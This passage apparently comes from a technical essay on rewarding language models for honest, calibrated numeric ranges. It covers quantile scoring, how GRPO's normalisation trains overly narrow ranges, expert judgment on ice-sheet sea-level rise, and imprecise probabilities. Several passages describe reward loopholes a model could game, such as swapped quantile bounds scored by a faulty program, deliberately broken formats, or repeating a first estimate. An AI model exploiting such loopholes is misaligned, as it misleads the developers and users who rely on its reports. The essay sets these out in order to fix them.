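On one task, the models estimated the grams of carbohydrate in a described meal, which people with diabetes need to know to choose an insulin dose. The smaller of the two models had an average error of 18.1 grams before training, 11.1 with the absolute-error reward and 11.5 with the other reward. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a lower error, 10.2 grams. But the critic predicted large errors better than the model's token probabilities or stated confidence did.

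An assistant could turn the critic's prediction into a range. If errors follow a normal curve, the half-width of a 90% range is about twice the expected absolute error, so a predicted error of 11 grams gives a range of about 23 grams on either side of the estimate. However, Dhaliwal and colleagues tested how well the critic ranks estimates, not whether its predicted errors are the right size. A single predicted error also doesn't indicate whether a cost is more likely to be far above the estimate than far below it.

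The critic isn't rewarded for sounding confident, which removes one incentive to overstate certainty. But users see its prediction only if the developer adds it to the answer, and GRPO doesn't use a critic.

### A reward for stated quantiles

An assistant usually answers once, in words, so it makes sense to score the quantiles it states, even though this is the least tested of the four designs. The specification below combines the scores already described with practical lessons from the other experiments.

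The prompt gives the unit and the date by which the answer will be known. After reasoning, the model writes a short note on what could make its estimate wrong, then gives its 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles in labelled fields. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a similar layout, with a field for uncertainty analysis just before the one for confidence. Its prompt also tells the model that it scores points for being well calibrated.

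Five quantiles are enough for a median, a 50% range and a 90% range, and asking for many more can cause formatting errors. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of time-series forecasting, asked language models only for medians because requests for many quantiles lengthened the output and caused formatting errors that persisted on retries.

For positive quantities, the reward is the negative of the weighted interval score (WIS), computed on the logarithms of the quantiles and the true value. Suppose the model's honest quantiles for an unspecified kitchen are $4,000, $11,000, $24,000, $51,000 and $150,000, but it could report $22,000, $23,500, $25,000, $26,500 and $28,000 instead.

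| Actual cost | Reward for honest quantiles | Reward for narrow quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| $60,000 | −0.47 | −0.82 |
| Average over the fitted curve | −0.55 | −0.84 |

The narrow answer wins when the kitchen happens to cost $25,000, but loses on average.

Answers with missing or unreadable numbers need a fixed penalty. If the penalty is only −1, the model does better by breaking the format whenever the top of its honest 90% range is more than about 750 times the bottom. The penalty should therefore be worse than any valid answer's score, but the WIS has no worst value. Capping the score would mean that honest quantiles no longer earn the best expected score. Turtel and colleagues limit the forecasts instead, treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, and set the penalty just beyond the worst possible score.

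The same idea works for quantiles. The developer sets wide limits for each question without using the correct answer, such as $100 to $10 million for a kitchen, and moves any quantile outside them to the nearest limit. If the bill is certain to be within the limits, the worst possible reward is −11.5, so the developer can give an invalid response −12.

A large penalty for omitting a number can make a model give numbers when nobody wants them. Dhaliwal and colleagues used an absolute-error reward that gave −500 for a missing number. After training with it, the smaller model gave a carbohydrate estimate in reply to 29% of requests that had nothing to do with food, compared with 8% after training with the other reward, which gave 0 for a missing number. The researchers suspect the penalty contributed, although the model did this 33% of the time before training. Training should therefore include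 ordinary requests, with a separate reward for answering them normally.

Quantiles can also be in the wrong order, with the 5% quantile above the 95% one. The interval score discourages this if the program calculates it correctly, because swapping the bounds of a 90% range adds 18 times the range's width to the score, wherever the truth falls. But a program that checks for a miss above the range only after ruling out a miss below it creates a loophole, since it applies only one of the two penalties when the truth falls between the swapped bounds.

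Suppose the model gives a lower bound of $60,000 and an upper bound of $1, and the kitchen costs $50,000. On the log scale, the width is −11.0. The faulty program adds 3.6 for the miss below and stops, giving −7.4, which is better than the 0 a perfect answer would get. The correct formula also adds 216 for the miss above. Scoring each quantile separately with the pinball loss avoids the problem. The developer can leave the quantiles unsorted during training so that the model learns the right order, then sort them before showing them to a user.

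Each training question should appear only once or a few times, to limit memorization. The final test needs new questions, ideally about events that happen after training ends. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes how answers can leak into a test if the background material contains later information or if the model saw the outcome in its original training data.

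The test should check several things:

- The share of outcomes below each of the five quantiles, before any rescaling.
- The average score, compared with the untrained model and with a simple forecaster like Ada, who gives every kitchen the same range.
- The same measures on subjects that were absent from training, where RLCR's calibration was much worse.
- The ranges the model gives in ordinary conversation, without the labelled fields.
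- Whether the model gives similar ranges when someone repeats the question.
- How often it gives invalid answers or quantiles in the wrong order.

If the developer samples several answers per question, the margin of error should depend on the number of questions, because all the answers to one question share the same outcome. Turtel and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole questions. They also repeated the training three times for two of their five rewards, which helps to separate the effect of a reward from random variation between runs.

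## Why can an honest reward still train narrow ranges?

Under a proper score, honest quantiles earn the best expected reward. A model learns to give them only if training maximizes expected reward, and the standard version of GRPO maximizes something else. After subtracting the group's average from each rollout's reward, it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

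Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. The division puts rewards for every question on the same scale, so a question with huge rewards doesn't outweigh the rest. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives this as a reason for GRPO's popularity.

When each question has one right answer, the division does little harm. If a model answers correctly with probability p, GRPO with large groups maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both derive. Both are highest when the model is always right, so the division just gives extra weight to questions the model finds very easy or very hard.

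However, a kitchen's description doesn't determine its cost. The same prompt could lead to a bill of $30,000 or $90,000, and the standard deviation of the rewards depends on which it is. Dividing by that standard deviation therefore changes how much each possible outcome counts.

### Overconfidence about chance events

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this on yes-or-no questions with the log score as the reward. They first made up 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own chance of a "yes". A minimal model had to learn those chances by picking a probability from 1% to 99%. They then used results from a large laboratory experiment to train a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in human cells.

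The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies (0.10 means 10 percentage points). RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide.

| Training method | Invented questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

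On the invented questions, standard GRPO trained the model to answer 99% for every category with a chance above one half and 1% for every category below it. All four methods had about the same accuracy, so a developer who checked only whether the likelier answer was right would have missed the problem.

To simplify their explanation, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and all the rollouts state probabilities close to 70%. Raising the stated probability improves the log score at a rate of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, if the event happens, and worsens it at a rate of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, if it doesn't. These two pushes cancel on average, because 0.7 × 1/0.7 equals 0.3 × 1/0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them the same size, so the stated probability keeps climbing because the upward push occurs 70% of the time and the downward push only 30%.

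Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, found the same effect in a larger system. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search old news and forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, many with more than two possible outcomes. In one comparison, they used the log score as the reward, with and without the division. On new events, the model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division appears to have made its forecasts worse.

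With the Brier score as the reward, the figures were 0.763 and 0.673, but part of that gap arose because the run with the division gave 121 invalid answers and the other gave 3. The division didn't significantly change how often the top-rated outcome was right under either reward. It mostly made the probabilities too extreme.

Ye and colleagues also prove that, for large groups, the division makes training act as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome. This can cause overconfidence, but it can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

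### What the division does to a range

No one appears to have published the effect on ranges, so the derivation below is new and still needs an experimental test. Suppose four rollouts give 90% ranges for the cost of a kitchen, all centred on $40,000 and differing only in width. The reward is minus the interval score, and ranges and rewards are in thousands of dollars.

| 90% range | Reward minus mean if the bill is 45 | After division | Reward minus mean if the bill is 70 | After division |
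|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–58 | +4 | +1.26 | −36 | −1.26 |
| 21–59 | +2 | +0.63 | −18 | −0.63 |
| 19–61 | −2 | −0.63 | +18 | +0.63 |
| 18–62 | −4 | −1.26 | +36 | +1.26 |

The narrowest range scores best if the bill is $45,000, which is inside every range, but the widest scores best if the bill is $70,000, which is outside them all. The widest range's advantage in the second case is nine times the narrowest's advantage in the first. Moving both bounds out by a dollar always adds $2 to the penalty for width, but after a miss it also removes $20 from the penalty for missing, a net reduction of $18. If the ranges contain the bill 90% of the time, there are nine hits for each miss, so the nine $2 increases cancel the $18 reduction.

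After the division, a miss widens the ranges no more than a hit narrows them. At 90% coverage there are nine hits for every miss, so the model learns to give narrower ranges. The two effects balance only at 50% coverage, when hits and misses are equally common.

This result does not depend on the nominal level, 1 − α. Widening the range costs 2 per unit after a hit and gains 2/α − 2 after a miss. Without the division, the expected cost and gain balance when coverage c satisfies 2c = (2/α − 2)(1 − c), which gives the honest answer, c = 1 − α. With the division, both rates become 1, so c is 50% whether the nominal level is 80% or 99%. The theorem in *ALPHABET* supports the same conclusion. For an honest 90% range, the division makes training weight misses as if they happened 1.2% of the time.

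If the belief follows a normal curve, a 50% range is about two-fifths as wide as an honest 90% range. With a standard deviation of 10, the 50% range has an expected interval score of 73 at the 90% level, compared with 41 for the honest range.

Groups of two rollouts show why training would still favour the 50% range. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with only two rewards, the division keeps only the sign of their difference. So the model learns whichever range wins more often, even if its wins are small and its losses are large. The 50% range scores better than the honest 90% range on about 56% of questions, and it beats any other range with the same centre more than half the time.

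The derivation makes several assumptions:

- The rollouts share a midpoint and differ only in width.
- In groups larger than two, the widths are similar enough that the truth is usually inside all the ranges or outside all of them.
- The groups are either pairs or large enough for their standard deviations to be stable.
- The small constant that programs usually add to the standard deviation, to avoid dividing by zero, is negligible.

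The first assumption matters most. Real rollouts also vary in their midpoints, and after a miss this variation adds to the standard deviation, which weakens the push to widen the range. If midpoints vary as much as half-widths do, the pushes to widen and narrow a 90% range balance at about 40% coverage, and more variation in midpoints lowers that figure further. The 50% figure is for the simplest case and may be optimistic.

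Asking for more quantiles reduces the narrowing. Suppose the model states the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, the reward is the WIS, and each quantile varies independently by the same small amount between rollouts. The balance point is then about 84% coverage for the 90% range and 38% for the 50% range. These ranges are still too narrow, but the inner quantiles keep the rewards from becoming nearly equal when the truth falls inside the 90% range.

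To test the derivation, a developer could train one model on the same numeric questions at nominal levels of 50%, 80% and 95%, with and without the division, and repeat each run several times. Coverage should follow the nominal level without the division, but with it should end up similar at all three levels, at or below 50%. The setup that Park and colleagues used, with a small model and 12 rollouts per question, would work if the model gave ranges instead of single numbers. A simpler first test could copy Bereket and Leskovec's invented questions and use a minimal model that sets only the width of the range.

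### What it costs to stop dividing

The fix is to subtract the mean but skip the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. For ordinary rewards, subtracting the mean doesn't change the direction of the average update. RLOO and PPO also avoid the problem, although PPO needs a critic.

Without the division, questions with widely spread rewards dominate the training. If the reward is in dollars, one question about a mansion could outweigh a hundred about small kitchens. Scoring the logarithms of the dollar amounts removes most of that imbalance without making honesty less rewarding. The developer can also divide every reward in a batch of many questions by the same number, which changes little except the size of the update.

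Some evidence suggests that leaving out the division has other benefits. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. When a group's true values are nearly equal, dividing by their small spread magnifies the noise. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the reward came from a noisy reward model, and made little difference when the rewards were noise-free.

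Gao and colleagues show that subtracting the mean can also favor rollouts that score higher than the others over those that improve the group's reward. This happens when a rollout's reward depends on the other rollouts, as it does when the developer scores the spread of many answers. A bonus for differing from the other rollouts then gets less than half its proper weight, and none in groups of two. They rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for answering survey questions in the same proportions as people. With two rollouts per question, the model trained with GRPO settled on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their corrected method, which credits each rollout with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

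The Distribution-Aware Reward largely avoids this problem because it already rewards each rollout for what it adds to the group. After the mean is subtracted, the average update still improves the CRPS, but of a group with one fewer rollout, which makes little difference with 12 rollouts.

### Five proper scores, five different forecasters

Even without the division, the choice of proper score can affect what a model learns. Turtel and colleagues used Dr. GRPO for all five of their rewards, with the same starting model, questions and number of training steps. The two Beta scores are both proper, but Beta(2,8) concentrates on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

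| Reward | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 |
| Untrained model | 0.110 | 0.186 |

Each row for a trained model comes from a single run. Across three runs with each score, the calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 for the log score and from 0.059 to 0.073 for the Brier score. The log score's advantage in calibration is therefore plausible but not certain. The average Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.165 and 0.166.

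A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a clearer difference between the two rewards. The models trained on the Brier score made better use of relevant information, while those trained on the log score were less biased and less erratic. Erratic errors matter to someone who asks once and acts on the answer.

The experiment used only yes-or-no questions, so it can't show which score trains the best ranges. The scores have the same ideal answer, but training stops before the model reaches it. Because the scores differ in how strongly they correct each kind of error, they can produce different models.

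*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* places rewards on a spectrum by whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. In its experiments, models tended to err in the direction their reward penalized less. The interval score slightly favors erring wide, because when the model's belief is a normal distribution, the score penalizes a 90% range that is 25% too narrow more than one that is 25% too wide.

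### Caps, anchors, rare misses and the wrong questions

Developers often limit how low a reward can go, because one enormous penalty can disrupt training. The *Tinker Forecasting Note*, in the documentation for the training tool retrain, recommends bounded rewards because they are easier to optimize. But capping a proper score can make it improper. Ye and colleagues give the example of a log score that treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. A forecaster who gives an outcome a 0.05% chance then does better by reporting zero.

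The effect on ranges can be much larger. Suppose the penalty for missing a 90% range is capped at $500,000, which a miss of $25,000 reaches. If the model's belief is a normal curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, the range with the highest expected reward still covers about 90% of it. Coverage falls to 85% at a standard deviation of $50,000 and 71% at $100,000, and at $200,000 the best range is a single point. Limiting the stated quantiles instead of the reward avoids this, but a true value beyond the limits can still cause a very large penalty.

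Many training programs also penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour, which helps keep its writing coherent. If the model's original ranges were too narrow, this penalty pulls its new ranges back towards the narrow ones. In theory, the best policy weights the original probability of each answer by exp(expected reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

The honest and narrow quantiles for an unspecified kitchen earn average rewards of −0.55 and −0.84. If these are the only two answers and the original model gives the narrow one ten times as often, a model trained with β = 1 still gives the narrow one about seven times as often. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives the honest answer nearly twice as often as the narrow one, and with β = 0.01, it almost never gives the narrow one. This fits the gene experiment, where the models trained without the division were well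 calibrated with a penalty of 0.001.

Both Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues dropped the penalty, which leaves less protection if training goes wrong. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in forecasting, standard GRPO-style updates could produce extreme overconfidence, gibberish or a collapse of training. The remedy was to remove the division, limit length, filter out gibberish and add a rule for stopping early.

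Rare misses make learning slow even when nothing biases it. Suppose a model's 90% ranges cover only 80% of outcomes, so misses are twice as common as they should be. The average push to widen the ranges is about a quarter of the random variation between questions, so it takes about 64 questions for that average to reach two standard errors. If 99% ranges cover 98%, misses are also twice as common as they should be, but it takes nearly 800 questions. More rollouts per question barely help, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

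A developer can reduce the noise by using larger batches of questions, which requires collecting more outcomes, or by training on less extreme quantiles, which leaves the far tails less tested. Replacing single outcomes with estimated probabilities would also reduce it. Bereket and Leskovec object that good estimates may not exist in advance, and that training on such estimates gives a model less opportunity to improve on them.

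Finally, a model can be well calibrated on its training questions but not on the ones users ask. Turtel and colleagues excluded events that they couldn't resolve unambiguously, and Ye and colleagues used topics that Polymarket's users had chosen to bet on. Similarly, a set of past kitchen bills that includes only finished jobs leaves out the projects that ran out of money, so a model trained on it would learn upper bounds that are too low for someone who hasn't started yet. The developer can collect outcomes for a sample of real users' questions, including jobs that went wrong, but this means waiting months for some answers and asking people to share their bills.

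## What should a range say when no probability is well founded?

Kitchen bills are slow to collect, but some questions have no such record at all. One is how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will add to sea level by 2100, because nobody has measured how ice sheets respond to warming on this scale.

Decision researchers call this deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) gives the usual definition. Uncertainty is deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, which model is right, which probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. The first two problems affect ranges. People who estimate kitchen costs from the same records will get similar ranges, but competent scientists can get very different ranges for an ice sheet because they chose different models, and there are no past cases to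 show which model is right.

### What "90%" means for something that happens once

In a 90% range for sea level in 2100, the 90% describes the forecaster, not how often the level will fall inside the range, because 2100 will happen only once. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis that the true answers to many different questions fall between her quantiles as often as she stated. The questions can be about snowfall, glaciers or satellite readings, and none has to repeat.

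This gives "90%" a meaning that someone can test, but it has two limits. First, a good record doesn't single out one range. Ada and Ben had the same coverage but gave very different ranges for the same kitchens. Second, the record comes from questions that are answered soon. A forecaster who is well calibrated about next year's melting could still be far too confident about 2100 if the ice starts to behave in a way nobody has observed.

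### What 22 experts expected of the ice

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and colleagues, 2019) combines estimates from 22 experts, weighted using the Classical Model. At 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, the combined median for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 is 26 cm and the 95% quantile is 81 cm. At 5 °C, the figures are 51 cm and 178 cm. Adding melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer water brings the 95% quantile for the total rise at 5 °C to more than 2 metres.

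The experts were less certain than the climate panel's 2013 assessment had been, although models and measurements had improved. The main reason was ice dynamics, or how fast the ice flows and breaks off into the sea. The combined figures don't show how much of the width comes from disagreement, because experts who are all unsure can produce the same wide range as confident experts who contradict one another.

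An assistant could pass these results on to a coastal planner in at least four ways. The single range below weights the two levels of warming equally and uses lognormal curves fitted to the published figures. The 15 cm in the last row is invented.

| Form of answer | What the planner would hear | What the planner still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | "The median is 36 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 140 cm" | How much depends on future warming |
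| A range for each scenario | "At 2 °C, the median is 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. At 5 °C, the figures are 51 cm and 178 cm" | How likely each level of warming is |
| Bounds on each quantile | "The median is between 26 and 51 cm, and the 95% quantile is between 81 and 178 cm" | Which end to plan for |
| A best estimate and its resilience | "My best estimate is 36 cm, but ten more years of measurements would typically move it by 15 cm" | How bad the worst cases are |

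### The case for each answer

A single distribution is the easiest to use. The planner can calculate the chance that a flood tops a wall of any given height, and evaluators can score the answer in the usual way. But someone has to decide how likely each level of warming is, and the planner sees only the resulting distribution. If the 5 °C case gets a weight of 20%, the 95% quantile is about 106 cm. With a weight of 80%, it is about 165 cm.

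Scenario ranges leave that choice visible. They suit conditions that people can influence, such as emissions, and conditions that the planner may know more about than the assistant does. But readers may assign bad probabilities of their own, for instance by treating the scenarios as equally likely or by planning for the middle one. Each range also still depends on one distribution, so giving a separate range for each level of warming doesn't resolve the disagreement about ice dynamics.

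Bounds on quantiles come from imprecise probabilities, which replace a single distribution with a set of them. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give the example of an urn with ten balls, where you know that three are red but don't know the colors of the rest. The chance of drawing red is at least 30%, but you can't justify a more exact figure. Similarly, the bounds in the table hold whatever weights the planner gives to 2 °C and 5 °C. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes how researchers have started to apply such sets to language models, for example to represent the possible continuations of a creative text.

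In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticizes official forecasts that give one number when different reasonable assumptions would give very different ones. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 prediction that health-care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski prefers a range based on weak assumptions, because stronger assumptions make an estimate more exact but less believable.

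A planner can't always choose between options from bounds alone. Given a set of distributions, one wall is clearly better than another only if it is better under every distribution. A high wall may be best at 5 °C and a waste of money at 2 °C, so the bounds don't rank it against a lower one. The planner then needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst distribution or averaging them all, but averaging requires the weights that the bounds were meant to avoid.

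In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis defends giving precise probabilities even for rough guesses. If his best guess for the chance of a famine is 12%, rounding it to 10% or saying "unlikely" loses information, and anyone who has to act today does slightly better with 12%. To avoid misleading people, he also says how resilient the guess is, for example that another five hours of work would probably move it by six percentage points. In another example, he guesses that the Mediterranean covers 300,000 square kilometres and expects to be wrong by a factor of ten. The real figure is about 2.5 million, roughly eight times his guess.

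A planner can use an estimate's resilience, meaning how well it would hold up against new evidence, as well as the width of its range. Suppose two forecasters each describe future sea level with a normal curve that has a standard deviation of 50 cm. If ten years of measurements would typically move the first forecaster's best estimate by 40 cm, the standard deviation left afterwards is 30 cm, because 40² + 30² = 50². If the same measurements would typically move the second forecaster's estimate by only 10 cm, the standard deviation left is 49 cm. Both forecasters give the same 90% range today, but only the first gives the planner a good reason to build a wall that can be raised later.

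How much an estimate might change depends on which evidence the forecaster has in mind. A reader of the forum version of *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* pointed out that this evidence could be what the forecaster expects to learn, what harder thinking would reveal, or what a better forecaster would say. An assistant should therefore say which it means. Someone with five minutes to spare can act on "a web search could change this a lot", and a planner who reads "only decades of measurements would change this" knows not to wait for a better estimate.

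### Why honest imprecision is hard to reward

A forecaster who has one distribution in mind gets the best expected interval score by reporting that distribution's quantiles honestly. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) proves that no similar score rewards honest reports of imprecise probabilities.

A forecaster gives a lower probability p and an upper probability q for a single event, such as the ice sheets adding more than a metre to sea level by 2100. One natural score uses whichever bound was closer to the outcome, so the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. An answer of "0% to 100%" then gets a perfect score every time, so the evaluator has to add a penalty for width. The table shows the total penalty at three different width penalties. For the reports in the table, the total is the same whether or not the event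 happens.

| Report | No charge for width | Charge of 0.25 × width | Charge of 1 × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| 40% to 60% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 25% to 75% | 0.06 | **0.19** | 0.56 |
| 0% to 100% | **0** | 0.25 | 1 |

In each column, one report beats the other three whatever happens. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with a charge of 1, where a forecaster whose evidence supports 25% to 75% does better by claiming exactly 50%. With a charge of 0.25, a forecaster whose evidence supports 40% to 60% does better by pretending to know less. The width of the best report depends only on the evaluator's charge, not on the evidence.

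No continuous scoring formula can make the honest report the only best answer for every probability interval. Each report gets one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. For an honest report to be the only best answer, no other report can score at least as well in both cases. So of any two reports, the one that scores better in one case must score worse in the other, which places all the reports along a single line of trade-offs. But an interval has two ends that can move independently, and a continuous score can't arrange all the intervals along one line without giving two different intervals the same pair of scores.

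The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The score is a single number.
- It depends only on the report and the outcome.
- It changes smoothly, so a tiny change to a bound can't make a large difference.
- A forecaster has no reason to give a report if another one scores at least as well whatever happens.

The same problem affects numeric estimates when the forecaster gives bounds on a quantile. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a version of the result that covers this case. It uses a stricter standard of honesty, in which a set of distributions is honest only if it does at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the set.

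Suppose Ana is sure that the chance of an event is 60%, and Raj thinks it is somewhere from 50% to 70%. To reward Ana for reporting her belief, a scoring rule must give "60%" a better expected score than "50% to 70%" when the chance is 60%. To avoid penalizing Raj for reporting his, the rule must give "50% to 70%" an expected score at least as good as that of "60%", whichever chance in his range is right. His range includes 60%, so no rule can do both.

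Ordinary prediction intervals avoid the problem because their two ends are quantiles of one distribution. Some ranges of probabilities avoid it too. For example, a weather service may have an exact figure for the chance of rain but publish only "20% to 30%". *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, by Mitchell and Ferro, derives proper scores for this case, with bins fixed in advance. Applying the Brier score to the middle of the bin works only if the bins are equally wide. With bins of 12.5% to 25% and 25% to 50%, a forecaster who believes 27% expects a better score from the lower bin, even though 27% falls in the upper one.

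### Do the ways around the theorem help with training?

Philosophers draw different conclusions from the theorem. Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb told Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler that they see it as another reason to reject imprecise probabilities. James Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, would rather give up the assumption that a single number can measure accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would accept scores under which the honest report is one of several best answers. The urn example supports keeping imprecise probabilities, since the difficulty of scoring "at least 30%" is no reason to believe a more exact figure, but a developer still needs a reward to train an assistant.

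Seidenfeld and colleagues give a range two scores, one for each bound, instead of a single score. They compare ranges by the lower bound's score and use the upper bound's score only to break ties. Under this rule, a forecaster who judges each report by its expected score under the least favourable probability in their range does best by reporting their honest bounds. This would not hold if the two scores were added together, because "50%" would then score better than "0% to 100%" whatever happened.

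Singh and colleagues include the forecast's user, a planner who will act on some weighted average of the distributions in the reported set. The forecaster gets a share of the benefit. If he knew the weights, he could report just that average, so the planner draws them at random after receiving the report and tells him beforehand only how likely each choice of weights is. Leaving a distribution out would then lead to an action the forecaster considers worse under some weights, so reporting the whole set is best.

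Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, use an ordinary proper score but ask for every forecast the person would find acceptable under it. The answer depends on how the person makes decisions. Someone who accepts any forecast that is best under at least one of their probabilities reveals their exact set of probabilities. Someone who rejects a forecast only if another is better under all of their probabilities reveals the set with its gaps filled in. Someone who prepares for the worst case reveals a single number, which under the Brier score is 50%, or the nearest end of their range if the range excludes 50%.

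These methods are all hard to apply to reinforcement learning because they assume a forecaster who already has a set of probabilities and uses it to choose a report. A training program has only the outcomes, and it rewards the model for its average score on them. If it scored a lower and an upper bound separately with the Brier score, training would push both towards the same observed frequency, and the interval would shrink to a point. Singh and colleagues leave the use of their score in machine learning to future work.

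Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, replies that training needs smooth, single-number scores and that some dishonesty under them may be harmless or even useful. For example, a score could push an overcautious expert to give a more informative answer. That is reasonable if the developer knows which way the forecaster errs. But the developer would then be choosing the range's width, as with the charges in the table, so users shouldn't read the width as a measure of how much uncertainty the evidence leaves.

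Evaluators can still test imprecise forecasts without rewarding them. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a set of forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen is between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If an assistant gives each of ten events a 20% to 40% chance, between two and four of them should happen. For bounds on a 95% quantile, at most about 5% of outcomes should exceed the upper bound, and at least about 5% should exceed the lower one. A range of 0% to 100% always passes, so the test can detect bounds that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide.

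The other forms of answer are easier to train. Scenario ranges can use "called-off" forecasts, Seidenfeld and colleagues' term for forecasts that count only if their condition comes true. The model gives a range for each scenario, and the program applies the interval score to the range for the scenario that occurred. This works for a kitchen whose walls may contain asbestos, but the model gets little training on scenarios that rarely occur, and the ice-sheet scenarios won't have outcomes until 2100.

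A developer can score resilience without waiting for the true value. The assistant gives an estimate and a 90% range for what its estimate will be after a web search, then searches and estimates again. The developer scores the range against the second estimate. The developer also has to reward the second estimate separately for accuracy, or the model could score perfectly by always repeating its first estimate.

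### Does deep uncertainty always call for a very wide range?

A wide range can hide things that people do know, so the widest range isn't always the most honest one when nobody knows the right model. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine finding a coin outside a factory that makes two kinds of trick coin, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. The range "between 25% and 75%" wrongly includes a fair coin, which the factory doesn't make.

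Estimates of sea level rise could have a similar gap. Suppose melting ice adds 20 to 40 cm if an ice shelf holds and 120 to 160 cm if it collapses (the figures are invented). "20 to 160 cm" is correct, but it might lead a planner to build for 90 cm, which is too high if the shelf holds and too low if it collapses. Giving both ranges is more informative, and neither is very wide.

Combining experts' estimates can also hide something the experts agree on. Schervish and colleagues describe two experts who both consider two events independent. One gives the events probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the other 60% and 80%. In the average of their distributions, each event has a 50% chance, but if the second happens, the chance of the first rises to 56%. If the events were heavy ice loss in Greenland and in Antarctica, the average would link them even though both experts reject a link. This would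 matter to the planner because a very high total is more likely when heavy losses tend to happen together.

Even when the worst case is deeply uncertain, we can also sometimes make firm statements about other parts of the distribution. The experts' combined median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level is 26 cm at 2 °C of warming, and higher at 5 °C. Whatever weights the planner gives the two cases, the ice sheets have at least an even chance of adding 26 cm or more. A town whose sea wall would fail at that level can use this estimate without knowing how fast Antarctica could collapse.

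A range can also be too narrow, because it may depend on a model that many experts doubt. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for total sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. An assistant that repeated only the range would quote the panel accurately but omit the possibility of a much larger rise, which is what a planner most needs to know.

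The assistant should first look for a condition that separates the possible outcomes into cases, such as the level of warming or the state of an ice shelf. If it finds one, it can give a range for each case and mention any serious model whose estimate falls outside those ranges. If it doesn't, it should give one wide range, preferably with a note on what evidence would narrow it.

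## How wide should the range be for the person who asks?

An assistant with a well-founded distribution still has to choose which part of it to report. Two people who ask the same question may need different numbers, because the same error can have worse consequences for one than for the other.

Suppose someone has to commit to one number q, such as a budget, before learning the true value. Each unit by which q falls short costs them a, and each unit by which it overshoots costs b. Raising q by one unit saves a if the true value is above q, which has probability 1 − F(q). It costs an extra b if the true value is below q, which has probability F(q). Raising q pays until the two balance:

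a(1 − F(q)) = bF(q), so F(q) = a/(a + b).

The best single number is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile, which is the median if both mistakes are equally bad. The user's expected loss is (a + b) times the expected pinball loss for that quantile, so pinball loss both makes an honest quantile the best answer and measures what the user stands to lose. *Evaluating quantile assessments* also relates linear scores like this to a realistic decision problem.

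### When to leave for the airport

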